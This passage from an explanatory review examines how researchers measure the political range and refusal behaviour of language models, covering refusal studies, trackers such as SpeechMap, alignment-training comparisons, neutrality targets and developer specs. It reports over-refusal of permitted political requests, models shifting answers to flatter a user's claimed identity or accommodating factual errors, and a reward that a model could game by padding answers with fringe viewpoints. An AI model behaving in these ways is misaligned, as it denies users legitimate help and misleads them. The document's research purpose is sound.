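*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found a similar problem with questions about political figures. Some answers counted as refusals only said that the model didn't know the person, which is missing knowledge rather than censorship. But two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian, their main language, so weak language skills are an unlikely reason.

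Refusal rates also vary with the country where the developer is based. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) found that models from China refused substantially more often than models from elsewhere. The Future of Free Speech tested eight models with more than 500 prompts and ranked two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, as the most restrictive. It also found that refusals had become less common since 2024.

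The Oversight Board found that refusals can depend more on the country a request is about than on the country that produced the model. The Board asked models for critical flyers and satirical poems about authorities in ten places. Five actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive group and 14% of requests about the permissive group. The table gives the rates for eight of the ten models.

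| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4, an American model, refused more often than either DeepSeek model. All the prompts were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so the user's language and location can't explain the gap. Local law may not fully explain the refusals either, since Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Models may learn from their training data that some governments are sensitive subjects, regardless of the law. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause.

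### Independent trackers and outside filters

SpeechMap, an independent project, asks models to write contentious political and moral arguments and publishes the results. By early 2026 it had collected about 569,000 responses from 269 models. A judge model labels each response as complete, evasive or denied, which separates hedging from refusal. About 64% of the responses were complete, 7% evasive and 28% denied.

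When SpeechMap replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with Grok 4.1 Fast, about 5% of the labels changed. By the published counts, 97% of those changes moved a response into or out of the evasive category. Grok relabelled about a third of the responses that GPT-4o had labelled evasive, compared with about 3% of those it had labelled complete. Judges therefore identify refusals much more consistently than evasive responses. Switching judges also lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's share of complete responses from 27.1% to 20.8%, although the average for all models barely changed.

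SpeechMap's numbers differ greatly from Anthropic's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the requests in Anthropic's test, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave complete responses to only 29% of SpeechMap's. The models differ, but the main reason is probably that SpeechMap deliberately chooses more contentious requests. Rankings also vary between trackers. The Future of Free Speech ranked GPT-5 second and Claude Sonnet 4 third among eight models, while an early SpeechMap ranking put OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th out of 19 developers.

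SpeechMap also recorded a case where instructions caused most of the missing answers. Grok 4 Fast with reasoning scored 77.5%, then 94.1% after xAI changed the system prompt to reduce refusals. The change closed about three quarters of the gap to 100%, so the model evidently could already write those answers.

Filters outside the model are harder to study because a tester may not notice them. The Oversight Board switched off the optional filters of the cloud services it used, and none of the remaining errors was a moderation flag, so the refusals it recorded probably came from the models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* tested Gemini through its web interface and attributes the higher refusal rate there to safety filters. Sending the same questions to the same model through a web interface and a cloud service would show how much the filters contribute.

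A filter can also replace an answer without blocking it. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* (2026) describes the filters around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. When a filter triggers, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The API identifies the model that answered, but consumer apps do so less clearly, so a tester could easily record Opus's answer as Fable's. These filters don't target politics, and after Anthropic updated the filters in July 2026, SpeechMap found changes on only a small fraction of its prompts.

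Repeated testing can show where such a filter begins to block requests, but not who set that boundary. The US Commerce Department reviewed Fable's new cybersecurity filter before the model returned to service, and SpeechMap points out that Fable's answers would look the same if Anthropic had chosen the limits alone.

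## Whether a wider range means better alignment

In Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's study, Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67.5% of the political map and Claude 2.1 covered 0.3%. These figures alone don't show which model is better aligned. A range is evidence about alignment only if alignment training affects it, because otherwise it would be the same whether the training succeeded or failed. Judging alignment from a range also requires a target, meaning a statement of which positions the model should express and when.

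Comparing two companies' models can't show what alignment training did, because the models also differ in size, age and training text. Comparing one model before and after that training is more informative.

### One model before and after alignment training

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The base model had only learned to predict text, while Llama 2 Chat had also gone through alignment training. Both models answered 434 short questions on controversial subjects and 50 open-ended questions, five times each. The researchers also tested the base model with three example questions and answers in the prompt.

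To measure how much the five answers varied, the researchers reduced each one to its set of word stems. The similarity of two answers is the number of stems they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two answers have 60 stems each and share 30, their similarity is 30/90, or 0.33.

| Model | Similarity, controversial questions | Length | Similarity, open-ended questions | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
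| Llama 2 base | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Llama 2 base with examples | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 | 0.36 | 355 |

Alignment training made the answers more alike and, on the controversial questions, about eleven times as long. Longer texts tend to share more common words, but length can't fully explain the similarity, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were the most alike and less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's.

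GPT-4 then classified each answer to the controversial questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while the chat model gave both sides much more often and was more consistent from one answer to the next. Suppose five people ask the same question. The base model might answer "yes" to three and "no" to two, while the chat model gives all five the arguments on both sides. The base model's answers vary more, but each person asking the chat model sees more than one view. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

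The label "both" is a crude measure of that shift. One of the questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a model that starts presenting both sides of that question has not improved. An answer can also mention two sides and still favour one. Mundada and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on human preferences systematically favoured certain positions, which could happen even as two-sided answers became more common.

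The researchers also checked whether alignment training had removed useful content. On the open-ended questions, when the base model's answer included something the chat model's answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base model's answer as unhelpful. This suggests that little of value was lost, but GPT-4 had also been through alignment training, so its ratings may reflect the same standards. A clumsy argument for an unpopular view could easily get a low helpfulness score. The questions also include requests for advice on matters such as time management, so they aren't a strong test of whether training removed political views.

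With well-chosen examples and hints about content, the base model could produce answers as similar to the chat model's as the chat model's answers were to each other. The training therefore seems to have changed which answers the model tends to give much more than it expanded the range it can give. Lake and colleagues did not test whether a determined user could still get the chat model to express every position the base model would. Testing this would require persona prompts and refusal tests on both versions.

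### Training a model to cover more viewpoints

Lake and colleagues studied a model whose developer had not set out to increase Overton pluralism. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present several viewpoints when a prompt doesn't ask for them.

Their reference viewpoints came from ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 social situations with machine-written viewpoints that people later reviewed. The researchers removed near-duplicates and used a language model to add viewpoints until every situation had at least five. This raised the share of situations without redundant viewpoints from 48.0% to 90.8%. They also trained a similarity estimator, a small model that scores how close two sentences are in meaning.

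During training, the model writes a list of viewpoints followed by a readable summary. The estimator matches each listed viewpoint to at most one reference viewpoint, so five wordings of the same idea can't earn credit five times. The reward for an answer is

*R* = *α*₁ × coverage + *α*₂ × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of reference viewpoints that the list matches, and uniqueness is the share of listed viewpoints that differ from one another. The two weights *α* balance coverage against uniqueness. The format term adds at most 0.2 to the reward for following the required layout. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

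The main test used 2,000 situations and a separate model that judges whether one text follows from another. The table gives average scores for how well the answers matched the reference viewpoints.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for several viewpoints | After training, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |

The trained 3-billion-parameter model was 37.4% more accurate on this test, in relative terms, than GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. So training can change how many viewpoints a model offers, and here it had a much larger effect than asking for more of them.

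The size of the benefit to readers is less certain. The test viewpoints come from the same machine-written collection as the training data, and the references and the trained model's lists both follow a sentence template, so some of the gain may come from learning that style. Fu, Son and Bogunovic also report good results with GPT-5.4 as a judge and on OvertonBench. But in the main test, nobody who holds a viewpoint judges whether the answer represents it.

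Like OvertonBench, the reward doesn't penalise a model for adding viewpoints that don't belong. Suppose there are five reference viewpoints and an answer lists four distinct viewpoints, three of which match. Its coverage is 0.6 and its uniqueness is 1. If the model adds six more distinct viewpoints that match none of the five, both scores stay the same. A model could therefore get a high reward while presenting fringe opinions alongside serious ones.

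### Four targets for a model's range

People who study or build these models have proposed at least four targets, and they call for ranges of very different sizes.

One option is to cover every reasonable view. The best argument for it is that users can't request a view they have never heard of. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls. He held that a free society will always contain reasonable people who disagree, and he deliberately left "reasonable" vague. Fisher, Appel and colleagues share Sorensen and colleagues' concern about false balance, and warn that answers that include everything become long and tiring to read.

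A second target is political neutrality, which Fisher and colleagues define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no model can fully achieve it, because a moderate answer is also a political position and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. No one can fully verify it either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. And because models choose their words partly at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

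These arguments rule out an answer that is neutral in every sense, but not narrower standards, such as giving equally good help to both sides of a named dispute. Fisher and colleagues take a similar view. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. The table describes five of them and how each would affect a model's range.

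| Approach | What happens | Consequence for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines political questions | It contains no positions |
| Reasonable pluralism | Each answer presents all reasonable views | Several views per answer, with little need to change between users |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same answer | Narrow across users |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | As wide as the users' opinions |
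| Neutrality through diversity | Different models have different leanings | Each model's range can be narrow |

The other three are avoidance, where the model gives related information without answering, and two kinds of disclosure, one telling users about the bias in a single answer and the other about the bias in a whole system. Fisher and colleagues assess all eight for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control.

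A company could therefore say it aims for neutrality and build a model with no range, or one that agrees with everybody. Reflective neutrality seems the hardest to defend as neutrality. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that it may reinforce users' biases, and it is hard to distinguish from the flattery that other researchers treat as a fault.

A third target is a model that will argue for any view on request. This gives users the most control and suits anyone who needs arguments for views they don't hold, but it doesn't help someone who asks a plain question and doesn't know which views to request. It also lets the author of a hidden system prompt choose which views other people read.

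The last target is a stable set of values that limits what a model will say. *VAL-Bench* (2025) tests for this with pairs of prompts drawn from real public controversies. The two prompts in each pair ask the model to support opposing views, and the benchmark measures how well the responses agree. An aligned system should keep the same stance in both, and neutral stances count as consistent. The benchmark doesn't judge which values are desirable.

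By this standard, the model from the tax example that objects to every request for an essay in favour of the proposition is better aligned than the one that writes the essay. Anthropic's even-handedness test, which also uses pairs of opposing requests, would score the second model higher, as long as it helps the other side equally well.

The argument for stable values in *VAL-Bench* is reasonable when a model is giving advice. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague's fraud shouldn't get a different moral judgement because of how they phrased the question. The argument is weaker for essays, since a lawyer can argue either side of a case without abandoning any values. A benchmark of stable values would be more convincing if it separated requests for advice from requests for advocacy.

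### Why window area can't separate pluralism from compliance

Suppose two new models, C and D, reach the same four corners of the map under four personas, and both have a window area of 64%. Model C repeats whatever view it is prompted to give. It produces slogans when given the libertarian persona, and when a user asks a plain question, it gives one side. Model D's libertarian essay contains arguments that libertarians would recognise as their own, and it answers the plain question with the main positions people hold.

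Window area can't distinguish these models, because a slogan and a careful argument can get the same stance label, and the calculation leaves out the content of the answers to plain questions.

Window area can also understate how well a model represents different views. A third model might give the same balanced overview whatever persona the prompt describes. Its window area would then be zero, even if each answer represented every reasonable view.

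Sakhawat and colleagues' pluralism score wouldn't distinguish model C from model D either, because both argue whichever side the tester requests. A better test would ask people who hold a view to rate both the plain answer and the essay written for their side. Another would put a false claim in the persona prompt, for example that the United States has no income tax. Model C would build its essay on that claim. A model that represents libertarians fairly should leave the claim out or correct it, since libertarians know the tax exists.

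Answers can also vary widely without any pluralism when nobody has requested a side. In the study by Alali and colleagues, models tended to side with the country whose language the prompt used. A model that does this in a territorial dispute expresses both positions, but each user may see only one.

### Settled facts, disputed facts and conflicts of value

The right range also depends on the question. For a settled fact, the model's own answer should stay the same whoever asks. Several benchmarks assume this. *AssertBench* presents each well-supported fact to a model twice, once with the user claiming it is true and once with the user claiming it is false. It groups the results by whether the model judges the fact correctly when the user makes no claim, to separate the effect of the claim from ignorance. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 models the same questions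 while posing as users from different demographic groups, and checked whether the facts in the answers changed.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests what models do when the user's prompt contains an error. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into statements, so a question about Beijing can become the claim that it is the capital of Japan. Each question produced one true statement and three false ones, and the experiments used 895 true and 2,685 false statements across five languages. The prompts either asked the model to check the statement or asked for other information. The main finding, given in the paper's full title, is that models respond to factual errors "ambiguously and ineffectively". A model that vaguely accommodates both the error and the truth is worse than one that corrects the user, even though its range is wider.

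A disputed fact has more than one legitimate answer, but usually not many. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a dataset of such disputes, accepts both 26 and 27 August 1910 as Mother Teresa's date of birth. A good answer would give both dates and explain why they differ, but adding 28 August would make it worse. The dataset also has a field for a preferred answer, which fits the idea that a model can mention a dispute without treating both answers as equally likely.

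In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and checked whether four models acknowledged the disputes. None did so reliably, and reasoning before answering made them worse overall. Fane and Surdeanu argue that a confident single answer can fail people just as a one-sided political answer does, because the answer sometimes depends on which authorities a person recognises. This seems right for the status of a territory, but for a birth date the main problem is probably overconfidence.

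Better evidence may narrow a disagreement over values, such as whether the rich should pay more tax, but it won't settle it. A wide range of answers is most useful on these questions, because people want both an overview of the positions and help with their own. The table gives a reasonable target for each kind of question.

| Question | Plain question | The user mentions a political identity | The user asks for one side |
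|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | One answer | The same answer | Help with fiction or an exercise, without presenting the error as true |
| Disputed fact | The answers that have real support, and how strong it is | The same answers | The case for one answer, without hiding the dispute |
| Conflict of values | The main reasonable positions | The same positions | The best case for that side |

Fisher and colleagues' experiment shows what goes wrong when a model treats these cases alike. They tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, on several kinds of question and decided what type of answer they wanted for each. They wanted several viewpoints on political opinions, and GPT-4o gave them 99.3% of the time. They wanted a direct answer to 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but GPT-4o gave one only 64.6% of the time. Claude presented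 several viewpoints on 68.8% of these questions and avoided another 16.7%.

A count of viewpoints could reward Claude for a balanced discussion of whether slavery is acceptable, although few people want one. The exact percentages are uncertain, since GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and agreed with human annotators on only 75% of a small sample. The researchers also call their choice of desired answers subjective.

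People can disagree about how to sort questions into types. Fisher and colleagues cite the question of whether human activity causes climate change as a hard case for a fixed set of rules. The cause is a matter of evidence, but how much to spend on reducing emissions is partly a conflict of values, and users often ask about both at once. A single window area calculated from 62 propositions can't be compared with a different target for each one.

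### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which of the four targets applies depends on the situation. In the October 2026 version, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a perspective, but it should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

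This resembles a distinction in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) between instructions that only an explicit request can override and weaker guidelines that context can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the new version keeps this distinction and is similar to the old one in practice.

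Mowshowitz also reports that the Spec's absolute limits haven't changed. In the 2025 version, these include a ban on using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation and for "eroding participation in civic processes". The limits on political content therefore depend partly on how someone uses it. A user could presumably get one essay against immigration but not thousands of deceptive messages tailored to individual voters. Tests that request one essay at a time can't detect such limits.

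Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should act and why. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. On political topics, though, Anthropic's published aims for Claude are close to OpenAI's. Both companies want their models to be reticent by default but to make a strong case for most viewpoints on request. A model that followed either company's approach would probably look inconsistent on *VAL-Bench* whenever it wrote persuasive essays for both sides.

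Meeting a developer's target doesn't show that the target is a good one. *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility* (Engelmann and Movva, 2025) distinguishes pluralism in how developers build a model from pluralism in the values it expresses. Measuring the range of a model's answers captures only the values it expresses, so a model could have high coverage even if a handful of employees decided which views count as reasonable.

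OpenAI has compared its Spec with public preferences by asking people to rank four possible answers to each prompt, then having a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. OpenAI cautions that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so the ranking depends on which model interprets it. As an example, it cites the 2025 rule that a model should "generally" fulfil requests from across the opinion spectrum.

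The rule about inferred preferences is easier to test. A tester could measure displacement when a user asks for a conservative essay and again when a user only mentions being a conservative. Under the October 2026 Spec, a model's answers should shift a lot after the request and hardly at all after the remark. The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested shifted substantially when the asker only claimed a political identity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. This test would show how far they fall short on political questions.
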